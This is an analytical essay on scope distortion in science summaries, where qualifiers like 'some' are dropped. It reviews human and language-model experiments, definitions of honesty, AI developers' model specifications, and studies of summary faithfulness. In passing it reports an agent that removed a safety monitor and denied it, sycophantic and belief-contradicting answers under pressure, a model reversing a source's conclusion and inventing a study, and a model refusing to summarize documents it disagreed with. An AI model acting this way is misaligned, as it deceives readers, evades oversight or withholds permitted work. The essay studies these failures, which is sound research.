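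Clelland and Haigh tested the advice on news headlines. They took 18 real headlines about health research, such as "Stroke Patients Recover Arm Use With Virtual Reality", and wrote two more versions of each, one with "Recovered" and one beginning "Some Stroke Patients". Each of 101 adults saw one version of every headline and estimated, among other things, what percentage of such patients would benefit.

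| Wording | Estimated share who would benefit |
|---|---|
| Generic ("patients recover") | 54.2% |
| Past tense ("patients recovered") | 55.0% |
| With "some" ("some patients recover") | 50.0% |

The past tense did not lower the estimate. The margin of error allows for a decrease of one or two percentage points, but not much more. Clelland and Haigh suggest that readers treat the two versions alike because neither indicates which patients, or how many, the headline is about. They conclude that writers have to state the limits explicitly.

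Adding "some" lowered the estimate by only four points, to 50%, which is well above the 22% average share for which annotators in the QuRe dataset used the word. A writer who knows the percentage should give it.

The estimate for the generic, 54%, is also far below the 90% that people inferred for lorches. A plausible reason, under the threshold model, is that people have no expectations about lorches, but most adults know that treatments don't help everyone, which lowers their estimates. If so, generics should be most misleading on unfamiliar subjects.

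### How laypeople and scientists read the same findings

Peters and colleagues put the same question to 432 people with different training. Of these, 192 had at most an undergraduate degree and 240 had a graduate or professional degree, mostly in psychology or biomedicine. An expert picked 18 findings from recent journal articles, nine in psychology and nine in biomedicine, and the researchers wrote three versions of each, one as a generic, one in the past tense and one with a hedge. Each person read all 18 findings, six in each form. They used five-point scales to rate how widely each finding applied, from "only to the people studied" to "all people", how credible it was, and how likely they were to read more about it, share it or use it.

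Across all the groups, including two language models that took the same survey, the past tense lowered ratings of a finding's scope by 0.36 points and a hedge lowered them by 0.30. But the past tense made findings 0.05 points more credible than generics did, while a hedge made them 0.14 points less credible. The gain from the past tense is too small to matter in practice, but it suggests that researchers have little reason to fear that readers will doubt a finding reported in the past tense.

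Background made a difference too. The table shows how far each group's ratings of generics were above or below those of laypeople.

| Group | How widely it applies | Credibility | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.18 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 | −0.17 (not significant) |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 | +0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 | +0.42 |

Experts from other fields did not differ significantly from laypeople on any of these ratings, so a higher degree alone doesn't seem to explain the caution. However, the sample included only 39 of these experts.

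Psychologists and biomedical researchers also responded more strongly to tense than laypeople did. The published coefficients imply that changing a generic to the past tense lowered ratings of how widely it applied by roughly a quarter of a point among laypeople, half a point among biomedical researchers and 0.7 among psychologists. This helps reconcile the survey with Clelland and Haigh's result. The past tense signals a limit mainly to readers who have learned to look for it, so it is least effective for those who are most likely to overgeneralize.

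Peters and colleagues consider two explanations for the experts' narrower readings. Experts may assume that everyone in the field mentally adds the missing qualifications, in which case they should rate generic and qualified sentences similarly. Or they may notice that a generic sentence is a broader claim and distrust it for that reason, in which case they should rate the two further apart. The ratings were further apart for experts than for laypeople, which supports the second explanation.

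Scientists write many generics that they would distrust in someone else's paper. Peters and colleagues suggest that this is because generics are short, journals limit space, and authors expect readers to supply the missing context, as they would themselves. They also mention the philosopher Olivier Lemeire's argument that generics help scientists agree on which categories matter in their field. That argument supports using generics among colleagues, but not in a summary for patients.

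These differences are modest. Wording, expertise, field and whether people were native English speakers together explained about 8% of the variation in ratings by people and models of how widely the findings applied. The survey also didn't separate how people interpreted a sentence from what they believed about the world. Someone who rates "obesity increases the incidence and mortality from some types of cancer" as widely applicable may be relying on what they know about obesity and cancer, not on the wording.

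### How language models read generics

Early tests checked which quantifier a model implicitly attaches to a generic. People often accept a statement with "all" when only the generic is true, agreeing, for example, that all ducks lay eggs. In a 2024 paper, Emily Allaway and colleagues prompted language models directly and found that the models also confuse generics with universal statements.

Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues avoided prompts, because small changes in a prompt can change the answer. They used the probabilities that a model assigns to words. For "tigers have stripes", they put "all", "most" and "some" in front of the sentence in turn and recorded which one made "stripes" most probable. More exactly, for each version they computed the average surprisal of the words after the verb,

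H = −(1/n) Σ log P(word | everything before it)

where n is the number of those words, and chose the quantifier with the lowest value. They tried this on sentences from websites and Reddit that already had a quantifier, and the method picked the original one more often than any other.

They then applied it to real generics, using three Mistral models. "All" and "most" each came out best for about 40% of the sentences, and "some" for just under 20%. The high figure for "all" suggests that these models overgeneralize as people do, but the researchers say they would need more detailed annotation to confirm this, because "all" is accurate for some of the sentences.

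The results for single sentences are less convincing. The method assigned "most" to "People adapt to total blindness" and "some" to "Ocean currents carry water over long distances". It identifies the quantifier that makes the rest of a sentence easiest to predict, which may not be the one a model would use when answering a question. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are of historical interest, but the study also found that context affects generics more than it affects sentences with quantifiers, as Sterken's theory predicts.

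Peters and colleagues tested newer models by giving ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 the same survey they gave people. Both models rated generics as more widely applicable and much more credible than laypeople did. Tense hardly affected their ratings. The coefficients imply that moving a finding into the past tense changed the models' ratings of how widely it applied by less than a tenth of a point. A model that rates "reduced" and "reduces" almost the same might also replace one with the other when it writes a summary, but the survey did not test that.

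There are several reasons to be careful with these results. The researchers collected 50 responses from each model in separate chats and treated each response as a ["pseudo-participant"]. But 50 chats with ChatGPT-5 are repeated samples from one system and can't vary as 50 people do. The small margins of error therefore show that each model answers consistently, not how other models would answer. Both models are also more than a year old.

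The models' high ratings may also sometimes have been right. DeepSeek often justified them by citing related studies or a scientific consensus, and some of the findings, such as the one about statins, have a great deal of supporting evidence. That evidence is a reason to think a finding applies widely, but it would still be wrong to attribute that breadth to a single study.

At the end of the survey, Peters and colleagues asked how best to report a statistically significant result with a medium-sized effect. Their supplement gives the counts behind the shares choosing each answer. For people, these counts include only those who made a choice.

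| Wording | People | ChatGPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "XYZ is an effective treatment" | 6% | 52% | 4% |
| "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" | 64% | 48% | 56% |
| "XYZ was an effective treatment" | 16% | 0% | 40% |

Most of the other people chose "might be". Many disliked that wording, and one complained that a writer "doesn't need any study at all to say that". People who objected to the generic often called it overconfident. Even the past tense had critics, including one who thought it could mean the treatment had stopped working.

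ChatGPT-5 defended the generic as the easiest wording for non-experts to understand and use. But laypeople in the survey read generics more broadly than the psychologists and biomedical researchers did, so a generic is more likely to mislead non-experts. DeepSeek gave generics the broadest reading of any group but almost never chose them, so how broadly a model interprets generics is a poor guide to whether it will write them.

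## When changing a claim's scope counts as dishonesty

Suppose a paper reports that 30 of the 100 patients in its trial benefited from a drug, and concludes that "some patients benefit from the drug." A model summarizing the paper leaves out the figure and the word "some", writing "patients benefit from the drug." Whether this is dishonest depends on the definition of honesty, and researchers have proposed at least four.

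### Four definitions and one missing word

The simplest definition of honesty is saying what you believe. Richard Ren and colleagues built the MASK benchmark in 2025 to test this in language models. They count a statement as a lie if the model believes it is false and says it to get someone else to accept it. To find out what a model believes, they ask about a fact in several neutral ways and check that the answers agree. They then give the model a reason to answer differently, for example by telling it to act as a company's publicist, and compare the answers. If the model gives the same wrong answer both times, they count it as mistaken but honest.

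By this definition, the summary is a lie only if the model believes that "patients benefit from the drug" is false. But the model may have learned from other trials that the drug helps most people, and so believe its own sentence while knowing that this paper claims less. A test of honesty in summaries therefore has to check what the model believes about the paper.

*Truthful AI* (2021), by Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, proposed a different standard, under which AI systems should avoid stating falsehoods, whatever the systems believe. The main reason was that outsiders can often check whether a statement is true but can rarely establish what a model believed or intended.

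This standard works much less well for a missing quantifier than for a wrong date, because theories of generics disagree about whether the sentence is false. On Cohen's absolute reading, a generic needs a majority, so 30% is too few. On Tessler and Goodman's account, the sentence is true if the prevalence threshold is below 30%, but nobody knows where the threshold is.

Measuring calibration has the same problem. Suppose a model is 90% confident in each of 100 sentences of this kind. It is well calibrated if about 90 of them are true, but a grader who requires a majority of patients will count fewer as true than one who accepts a sizeable minority, so the model could pass with one grader and fail with the other. Both graders would score "At least half of patients benefit" the same way.

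The broadest definition of honesty is non-deception, which means not creating false impressions, even with true sentences. Researchers disagree about whether the speaker must intend the false impression. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues argued in 2023 that a system deceives only if it intentionally causes a false belief that it does not itself hold. In a 2024 survey of AI deception, Peter Park and colleagues instead defined deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. They chose this wording partly to avoid deciding whether models have beliefs.

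Applying this definition requires knowing what readers conclude. If readers responded as they did to Clelland and Haigh's health headlines, they would guess 54% from the summary, which is 24 points too high. If the model had kept "some", their guess would still be 20 points too high, so keeping the quantifier without the figure would not prevent a false impression here.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

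Anthropic and OpenAI both publish descriptions of how their models, Claude and ChatGPT, should behave. Anthropic's, *Claude's Constitution*, was written mainly by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues and came out in its present form in January 2026. It treats being honest as part of being ethical, which generally takes priority over being helpful. According to the document, Claude should assert only what it believes, convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, and avoid trying to create false impressions, including through technically true statements, selective emphasis or misleading implicature.

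A model that drops "some" from a claim breaks the rule against deception only if it was trying to mislead, and in that case it breaks the rule even if the claim without "some" turns out to be true. A model that dropped the word without noticing may still have conveyed too much confidence.

As a rough check for manipulation, Askell and colleagues suggest that it is a warning sign if Claude is influencing someone "in ways that Claude wouldn’t feel comfortable sharing", or in ways that would upset the person if they found out. A patient deciding whether to take the drug would probably be upset to learn that the summary had left out the 70 people it didn't help. Askell and colleagues also want people to rely on AI as they would on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, with trust that depends on how reliable the source is. A missing quantifier undermines this kind of trust because a reader who never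 opens the paper won't notice the omission, and so has no reason to trust the next summary less.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) announced a version of the company's Model Spec organized around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this value means being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about". A model that has just read "some patients" in a paper knows that the claim is limited, so writing only "patients" arguably falls short of that standard.

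The version that OpenAI (2025) published a year earlier had a more specific rule against misleading people, which covered both "intentionally untrue statements" and "deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth". The 30% figure is information of that kind for anyone considering the drug. But "deliberately" limits this rule just as "trying" limits Anthropic's.

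The 2025 wording is a guide to OpenAI's thinking rather than its current rule. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list another revision, in August 2026, that clarified how models should handle unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about their limits. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October version with its predecessor and found them "philosophically and practically similar" overall, though his comparison concentrates on what is new and has a section on the rule against lying.

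In 2025, OpenAI gave an example of a white lie that resembles scope distortion. A user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him, and the model answers, "I’m sure she’ll forgive you if you’re truly sorry." OpenAI classed this answer as unacceptable. In the acceptable reply, the model said it couldn't predict what she would do. The first answer is wrong because it is too certain, since she might well forgive him. So OpenAI was willing to call an unsupported increase in certainty a lie, at least when the model made it to comfort someone.

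### Lying and misleading

Both companies prohibit misleading as well as lying. Philosophers disagree about whether the difference matters morally. The standard modern treatment is Jennifer Saul's *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012). In one of her examples, a dying woman asks her doctor whether her son is well. The doctor saw the son yesterday, when he was happy and healthy, but knows that he has since been killed. Saying "he's fine" would be a lie, but the true statement "I saw him yesterday and he was happy and healthy" would deceive her just as much.

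For Saul, a speaker lies by saying something they believe to be false in a setting where they believe they are vouching for its truth. Jokes, metaphors and slips of the tongue don't count as lies. She argues that misleading is not generally better than lying. If the doctor is wrong to deceive the woman, choosing the true sentence does not make the deception less wrong. Saul allows exceptions such as courtrooms, where it is a lawyer's job to ask follow-up questions.

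Jonathan Webber replied in 2013 that lying damages a speaker's credibility more than misleading does. Listeners who catch a speaker lying can no longer trust what the speaker says or implies, but those who catch a speaker misleading them can still trust the literal words. Clea Rees argued in 2014 that misleading is usually worse, because it exploits the listener's willingness to work out what the speaker means.

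Webber's argument applies better to a chatbot than to a printed summary, because a wary reader can ask a chatbot "how many patients?" and, if it never states falsehoods, rely on the answer. Rees's argument closely fits the missing quantifier, since "patients benefit" leaves readers to supply a quantity themselves, and they do so assuming the writer chose suitable words.

Andreas Stokke argues that the boundary between lying and misleading depends on which question the conversation is addressing. If the drug helps 30% of patients and someone asks whether it does anything at all, "patients benefit from the drug" is a fair answer. If someone asks whether it helps most people, the same words amount to a false "yes", which is much closer to a lie. Emanuel Viebahn argues instead that a speaker who misleads is lying only if they are committed to the falsehood. A writer accused of claiming that the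 drug helps most patients could accurately reply that the sentence never gave a number. On Viebahn's view, this suggests that the writer was misleading rather than lying.

### Whether a generic can be a lie

A generic statement can be a lie in extreme cases. For example, a sales representative who writes "patients benefit from the drug" while knowing that it has never helped anyone is lying, because the sentence is not true under any of the main theories of generics.

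If 30% of patients benefit, whether the generic sentence is true depends on the theory of generics. It is false if a generic must hold for more than half the category, or for nearly all of it, as Leslie's account probably requires for an ordinary benefit. A writer who knows the sentence is false lies by writing it. Nickel's account is more lenient, because someone could argue that the 30 patients are normal in one relevant way, perhaps because they have the form of the disease that the drug targets. The sentence would then be true but misleading.

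Lying also requires the speaker to believe that the sentence is false, and hardly anyone who uses generics has a view about what makes them true. A writer may know that exactly 30 patients benefited and have no opinion on whether that is enough to make "patients benefit" true. The unsettled meaning of generics is therefore a reasonable defence against a charge of lying, but not against a charge of misleading, which depends only on what the writer expects readers to conclude.

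In a 2018 chapter on lying and vagueness, Paul Égré and Benjamin Icard say that a speaker who is deliberately less precise than they could be is withholding information. If the speaker instead uses an expression that is true in one sense and false in another, Égré and Icard call it both a half-truth and a half-lie. Someone who knows what share of patients benefit but writes only "patients benefit" could be doing either, depending on whether they are avoiding the number or hoping readers will take the sentence to mean "most patients".

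"Patients benefit from the drug" may be false in only some conversations, depending on context. Saul thinks that context adds to what a speaker says only when the sentence would not otherwise be true or false. If Sterken is right that generics have a hidden element which works like the word "that", generics need context in this way. The sentence could then be true when two specialists are discussing who responds to the drug, and false as an answer to a patient who has asked whether it usually works.

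A summary can avoid some of this uncertainty because it is also a statement about its source. "The investigators concluded that patients benefit from the drug" is wrong if they concluded only that some do, since "some patients benefit" does not entail the generic claim. A reader can check this against the paper without knowing exactly what the generic means. People allow some looseness in reporting what others have said, so a paraphrase can say more than the source entails without being a false report. But a model that knows the investigators chose "some" and presents the broader claim as their conclusion is close to lying about what they wrote.

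### Dishonest because it predictably misleads

The best argument for calling scope distortion dishonest is that the reader ends up with the same false belief whatever was going on inside the model. Readers can't see that a qualifier is missing, but developers can find out by testing that models tend to drop it. If the errors mostly make treatments look better, they push many readers in the same direction, whereas errors in both directions would partly cancel out over many summaries. A rule that excuses all unintended distortions also gives developers a reason not to test for them.

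This argument would also classify honest writing as dishonest. If readers of "some patients benefit" guess that 50% benefit when the true figure is 30%, the argument implies that a model is dishonest even if it copied the sentence word for word. Careful writers often mislead hasty readers without being dishonest.

A defender could reply that only the avoidable error should count, meaning the error the model added to the source. In the headline experiment that would be about four percentage points, which seems too little to call dishonest. It could be much more on unfamiliar subjects, such as the invented lorches. This revised position is sensible, but it judges the model by whether it took reasonable care not to mislead the reader, and people who fail that test are usually called careless rather than dishonest.

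### An error unless the model knows better

On a second view, scope distortion is dishonest only if the model represents the narrower claim and states the broader one anyway. Otherwise, it is a failure of competence. People likewise distinguish a clerk who miscopies a figure from one who commits fraud by changing it, even if the two ledgers look the same. The distinction matters to developers because a model that misreads quantifiers needs to get better at reading, while one that knows the right quantifier and leaves it out needs different incentives. Improving competence does not necessarily improve honesty. In the MASK tests, larger models were more accurate than smaller ones but no more honest.

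This view is right about lying, but it excuses too much when a model doesn't check. In the example, the model has the paper in its context and could avoid the mistake by comparing one sentence with another, so ignorance is a much weaker excuse than it would be for a model answering from memory.

Evans and colleagues proposed that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known it. The idea resembles negligence in law, where a court considers what a reasonable person would have done and doesn't require proof of a motive. Their category covers falsehoods, so it has to be widened a little to include generics. A summary could count as negligent if it is likely to give readers a broader idea of the finding than the source supports, and if the model could have noticed this by rereading the source.

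When a model drops the word "some" from a claim, "negligence" usually describes the error better than "lie" or "innocent mistake". A developer is also negligent if it knows its model regularly drops quantifiers from medical summaries and releases it without a warning, even if nobody can say what the model believed.

Calling a scope change negligent requires someone to decide how much care is reasonable, and the answer will differ between a joke about a celebrity diet and a summary for an oncologist. Negligence also sounds milder than dishonesty, so a developer could use the word to play down a pattern of deliberate changes.

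### Simplification for a reader who wants the gist

The third position is that dropping "some" can be legitimate simplification. Every summary leaves things out, and someone who asks for one line has accepted that. A model that restored every dose, date and comparison would reproduce the abstract. Askell and colleagues say they don't want Claude to be helpful in a "hedge-everything" way. In a 2025 example from OpenAI, a user asks about a one-sentence definition of the US electoral college. The recommended reply is that the definition is accurate, short and probably good for a quick explanation, although it omits how most states award their votes.

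A short statement can still be true. Dropping "some" from "some patients benefit from the drug" saves only one word but makes the claim broader. "The drug helped 3 in 10 patients" is two words longer than "patients benefit from the drug" and far more informative. Brevity can justify leaving out the dose or the length of the trial, but rarely the quantifier.

A user who asks for the gist has also not agreed to a different finding. The 2025 rules let a user override the ban on misleading statements with an explicit instruction, but they did not let a model infer that permission. The same document allowed a model to invent government statistics for a satirical article, because a user who asks for made-up figures has no reasonable expectation of truth. Someone who asks for a short summary of a medical paper does expect it to be true. The October 2026 Spec, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, warns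 against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". A model does this when it assumes a patient would rather not hear about the 70 people who didn't benefit.

The defence sometimes works. If 97 of the 100 patients had benefited, "patients benefit from the drug" would be a fair summary for almost any purpose. The defence can also work when writer and reader share a convention, such as when a specialist skimming a list of one-line results knows that each has exceptions. When the model doesn't know who the reader is, it can give a short claim with the right quantifier and offer the details on request. In 2025, OpenAI recommended a similar approach for reporting the side effects of a model's actions when there are too many to list at once.

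### How to tell an error from dishonesty

Investigators can sometimes compare what a model did with what it said. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) mentions an OpenAI agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Logs can show that such a denial is false, but not whether the agent was still aware of its action when it answered. When a summary omits a quantifier from its source, comparing the two shows only that the claim changed, so an investigator needs further evidence about what the model understood.

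The most direct way to find out what the model believes is to give it the same paper in a new conversation and ask whether some, most or all of the patients benefited. As in MASK, the investigator should ask in several ways and set aside papers on which the answers disagree. The investigator should also ask what share of patients a reader would expect to benefit after reading the model's summary. Together, the two answers narrow down the possible explanations for a change in scope.

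| The model's answer about the paper | What it expects readers to think | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| "Most patients benefited" | Most patients benefit | It misread the paper |
| "Some patients benefited" | A minority benefit | It misjudges how people read generics |
| "Some patients benefited" | Most patients benefit | Carelessness or dishonesty |

Suppose a model writes 200 summaries and drops "some" from 40 of them. When asked directly, it gives the right quantifier for 38 of those 40 papers, so misreading explains only about two of the changes. In 10 of the other 38 cases, it expects readers to take the claim as covering a minority, which suggests it misjudged how they would read the sentence. In the remaining 28, the model can state the correct scope and predict that its sentence will mislead.

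Even those 28 cases don't prove dishonesty. A direct question draws the model's attention to the quantifier, which it may have overlooked while writing. Similarly, people who write "their" for "there" can correct it as soon as someone points it out. A correct answer shows that the model could have got the scope right, which is enough to call the error negligent, but calling it dishonest requires evidence that the model was using that knowledge when it wrote the claim.

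The investigator could get some of that evidence by requesting each summary twice, once neutrally and once as a user who says they hope the drug works. If "some" disappears equally often in both versions, the likely cause is habit. If it disappears from 28 summaries for the hopeful user and 5 for the neutral one, the model is adjusting the finding to please the user. OpenAI prohibited this as sycophancy in 2025, with a rule that the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases an objective question.

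The investigator can also read any reasoning the model writes before it answers. If the model noted there that only a third of patients benefited and then decided to keep the summary upbeat, that would be strong evidence of dishonesty. The lack of such a note means little, because models don't always write down what influenced them.

MASK is the closest existing study in design, since it compares a model's neutral answers with its answers under pressure. It found that many leading models from early 2025 contradicted their stated beliefs under pressure. Those models are now old, and the questions concerned facts rather than the scope of a source's claims. The pressure was also far stronger than in an ordinary request for a summary.

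Another 2025 study, *Machine Bullshit* by Kaiqu Liang and colleagues, measured indifference to the truth. The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech by people who don't care whether what they say is true. Liang and colleagues estimated how probable a model thought a statement was, recorded whether it went on to assert the statement, and calculated

index = 1 − |r|

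where r is the correlation between the two. An index near 1 means that the model's claims have little to do with its beliefs. A consistent liar would score near 0, like an honest speaker, because its claims depend on its beliefs in reverse. The index rose after the models went through reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The same calculation would work for scope. An investigator could record the probability a model assigns to most of the patients in a study having benefited, and whether its summary makes a generic statement. An index near 1 would mean that the model writes generic statements regardless of that probability, which would suggest carelessness.

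There is also a hint of dishonesty in the survey by Peters and colleagues. ChatGPT-5 often chose the generic over narrower wordings on the same list, so it can't have overlooked the alternatives. But the question asked which wording was best for a hypothetical result, so the model had no source to misreport, and it seems to have regarded the generic as good communication. A follow-up could give it a real paper and ask what share of patients non-experts would think the generic describes. Its answer could show whether it knew that they would be misled.

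## What to preserve when the source itself is overstated or false

Authors sometimes overstate their own findings, and a model that copies an overstatement word for word will pass a check that compares its summary with the source. A summary can follow either of two standards. Under the wording standard, it claims what the authors claimed, at the strength they chose. Under the evidence standard, it claims only what their study supports. Both standards produce the same summary when the paper is carefully written.

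### One abstract and 40 students

Suppose the authors of a paper end their abstract with "X improves memory", where X is a food supplement. In the methods section, they explain that they gave X to 20 students and a placebo to another 20, asked everyone to learn a list of 30 words, and tested them the next day. The students who took X recalled 15 words on average and the others recalled 12. If the standard deviation in each group was 4 words, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is

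3 ± 2.02 × 4 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 3 ± 2.6

or roughly 0.4 to 5.6 words. This is some evidence that X helps students recall a word list, though perhaps by less than one word. The authors didn't test older people, memory for faces or appointments, or whether the benefit lasts a month.

| Summary | Wording standard | Evidence standard |
|---|---|---|
| "X improves memory" | Meets it | Far too broad |
| "X may improve memory" | Too weak | Still too broad |
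| "Students who took X recalled about three more words from a list" | Too narrow | Meets it |
| "The authors conclude that X improves memory, based on a word-list test of 40 students" | Meets it | Meets it |

"X may improve memory" sounds less certain, but it still covers all people and all kinds of memory, not just students recalling a word list. The last summary meets both standards because it attributes the broad claim to the paper and gives the reader the facts needed to judge it.

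A model can write that last summary only if it has seen the methods. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares the claims at the start of a paper with what the paper reports later. The dataset has 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 machine-learning papers. A panel of eight language models found the relevant evidence in the rest of each paper and scored each claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated). It did this once from the paper alone and again with each peer reviewer's comments. Adding the comments raised 51% of the scores and lowered 33%, mostly by small amounts.

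Two researchers also rated 30 of the claims, and their agreement with the automatic scores was 0.62, where 1 is perfect. That is good agreement on a small sample, but the remaining disagreement shows why the evidence standard is harder to enforce. Competent readers may disagree about how much a study of 40 students can show, even when they can easily check whether a summary repeats "improves memory".

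### How often the source is already too strong

The wording standard is not good enough, because overstated sources are common, and not only in the generic titles and abstracts that DeJesus and colleagues counted in psychology. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the journal articles behind them and with 668 news stories. The study looked for three changes: more direct advice, stronger causal claims from correlational data, and results from animals or cells presented as if they applied to people.

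| Exaggeration | Press releases containing it | News stories, if the release had it | News stories, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claims | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal or cell results applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

The comparison is observational, so it can't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news. But a model that summarized one of these releases faithfully would repeat the exaggeration. Press offices seem to gain little from exaggerating. For example, 59% of releases with exaggerated advice got news coverage, compared with 52% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

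These percentages probably understate the problem, because Sumner and colleagues used the journal article as their baseline and some articles were already exaggerated. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) estimated that 40% of 168 articles based on correlational data already contained causal claims. Among press releases for the other articles, overstated causal claims fell from 28% in early 2014 to 13% in early 2015, just after the paper by Sumner and colleagues came out. Bratton and colleagues do not credit that paper with the change, which could be a natural fluctuation. They also note that the link between advice in press releases and advice in the news did not replicate in a later sample, so the figures for advice are the least reliable.

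In medical trials, researchers call this kind of reporting "spin". *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a breast-cancer trial that compared treatment A with comparator B in 400 patients. The hazard ratio for the disease getting worse was 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.14), so the rate at which patients got worse on A could plausibly have been anything from 26% lower than on B to 14% higher. The investigators concluded that A was "at least as effective" as B, with results "slightly favoring" it. Researchers who later rewrote the abstract to remove the spin changed this to "not more effective".

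The rewritten version is better but still not quite right, because many readers will take "not more effective" to mean that the trial ruled out a benefit, when the interval includes a fairly large one. People trying to correct an overstatement can overstate the opposite in this way. "The trial did not show that A was more effective" fits the evidence more closely.

Yun and colleagues gave 30 pairs of abstracts like these to 22 language models and asked how beneficial the treatment would be, on a scale from 0 to 10. Spin had raised medical experts' ratings by 0.71 points in an earlier study, and it raised every model's ratings by more, including those of models that were good at spotting spin when asked to look for it. The models then wrote plain-language summaries of the abstracts, and three of the models rated the treatments from those summaries. Their ratings were 2.5 to 4.3 points higher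 when the summary came from an abstract with spin. The models are now old and all the trials were about cancer, so the size of the effect may differ for newer models or other fields. Still, a summarizer that follows the wording standard will probably pass spin on.

Authors may not realize they are doing any of this. Peters, Krauss and Braganza (2022), in *Generalization bias in science*, argue that scientists automatically generalize from samples to larger populations, often unintentionally and without enough evidence. They base this on existing findings from across the cognitive sciences, not a new experiment. If they are right, a model can point out that a conclusion goes beyond its sample without implying that anyone was dishonest.

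Papers that test AI systems often have the same fault. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluated language models in medicine, law, coding and other fields. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts state conclusions about AI in general rather than about the models tested (95% confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%). In their hypothetical example, researchers test GPT-4o mini without reasoning, tools or web search and write in the abstract that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A journalist then reports that "AI fails at clinical diagnosis".

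A language model classified the abstracts, and Gringras and Salahshoor corrected the estimate for the model's errors using 231 papers they had coded themselves, where the share was 53.2%. The audit doesn't show that the broad conclusions are false, since a stronger model might have failed the same tests. The evidence standard is also limited by what papers report, because a summarizer can't restore a restriction that is missing from the source. Among papers on models with an optional reasoning mode, only 21% of the full texts disclosed whether it was on.

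Models that can read only the abstract have even less information. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B rate how strongly authors stated their main result in the abstract, discussion and conclusions of 14,149 articles from eight journals. In the humanities and social science journals, the three ratings were similar. In the other six, the discussion had the lowest rating, and the difference was usually statistically significant. Thelwall used one model and one publisher, and did not ask the model to summarize anything. The result therefore shows only that much of the authors' caution, as rated by this model, is in the discussion, which abstract-only readers don't see.

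### What models do with a claim they reject

A model may also think that a source is wrong. To find out what happens then, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of short documents for *Emergent Unfaithfulness*. The two documents in a pair describe the same large study in the same words and differ only in its conclusion. In one pair, the first document concludes that mRNA vaccines do not alter human DNA, and the second that COVID-19 vaccines alter it permanently. The researchers asked 22 checkpoints, which are saved versions of models, to summarize each document in one sentence, and an LLM judge decided whether each summary was faithful. On a sample of 100 summaries, the majority verdict of five people matched the judge's every time.

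The main measure is the faithfulness gap:

gap = % faithful when the model accepts the claim − % faithful when it rejects the claim

All 22 checkpoints had a positive gap, ranging from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. The gap was close to zero on contested questions, such as immigration policy or the nature of consciousness. The models could evidently summarize documents of this type, and became less faithful mainly when a document contradicted a firm belief they held.

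The table follows Tulu 3 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, through its later stages of training. Most of the gap appeared during direct preference optimization, a form of preference training that uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected.

| Stage | Faithful, claim accepted | Faithful, claim rejected | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 95.9% | 89.6% | 6.3 |
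| After preference optimization | 96.2% | 70.1% | 26.1 |
| Final model | 96.4% | 73.2% | 23.2 |

Faithfulness to accepted claims hardly changed, so almost all of the increase came from claims that the model rejected. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that the preference data taught the model to treat a faithful summary of a harmful claim as a bad answer. Their evidence is mixed. A reward model trained for the same family still scored the faithful answer higher in 79% of pairs on safety topics, compared with 97% on contested questions. When they repeated the preference stage with faithful summaries as the preferred answers, the gap fell from 21.6 points to 10.7. They didn't measure whether the retrained model was less safe.

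The rate of reversed conclusions matters more for honesty than the gap, which counts refusals and reversals as equal failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, but much of it came from refusals. In the runs without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), it refused to summarize 17.0% of the documents it disagreed with and reversed the conclusion of 1.9%. GPT-4o refused 0.2% and reversed 8.7%. One document concluded that children of same-sex parents grow up psychologically damaged. GPT-4o wrote in its summary that a comprehensive international study had found "no evidence" of harm. Readers of that summary would believe in a study that doesn't exist. If GPT-4o had refused, they would have known that they had no summary.

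Reversals may also be rare outside this experiment, whose test documents were written to sound authoritative. When Zahraei and colleagues tested seven models on 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation, only 2 of 4,592 responses reversed the claim. The models mostly weakened it instead, which is undergeneralization. So a model can broaden claims it treats as credible and weaken those it treats as doubtful, and a test that measures only overgeneralization would miss the weakening.

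### Why "claims" can be an unfaithful word

Zahraei and colleagues mark a summary as unfaithful if the document presents a result as "confirmed" and the model writes that the study "claims" it. They accept a summary that reports the result and adds a separate note that it may be wrong. This may seem backwards, since the note expresses much more doubt than the word "claims".

The rule is right on this point because a verb like "claims" doesn't show whose doubt it expresses. If a summary says that a study "claims" a supplement works, the authors may have been tentative, or the model may distrust them. A reader who guesses wrongly will misjudge either the paper or the model. If the model's disagreement is in a separate note, the reader can see both it and how sure the authors were, then decide which to believe.

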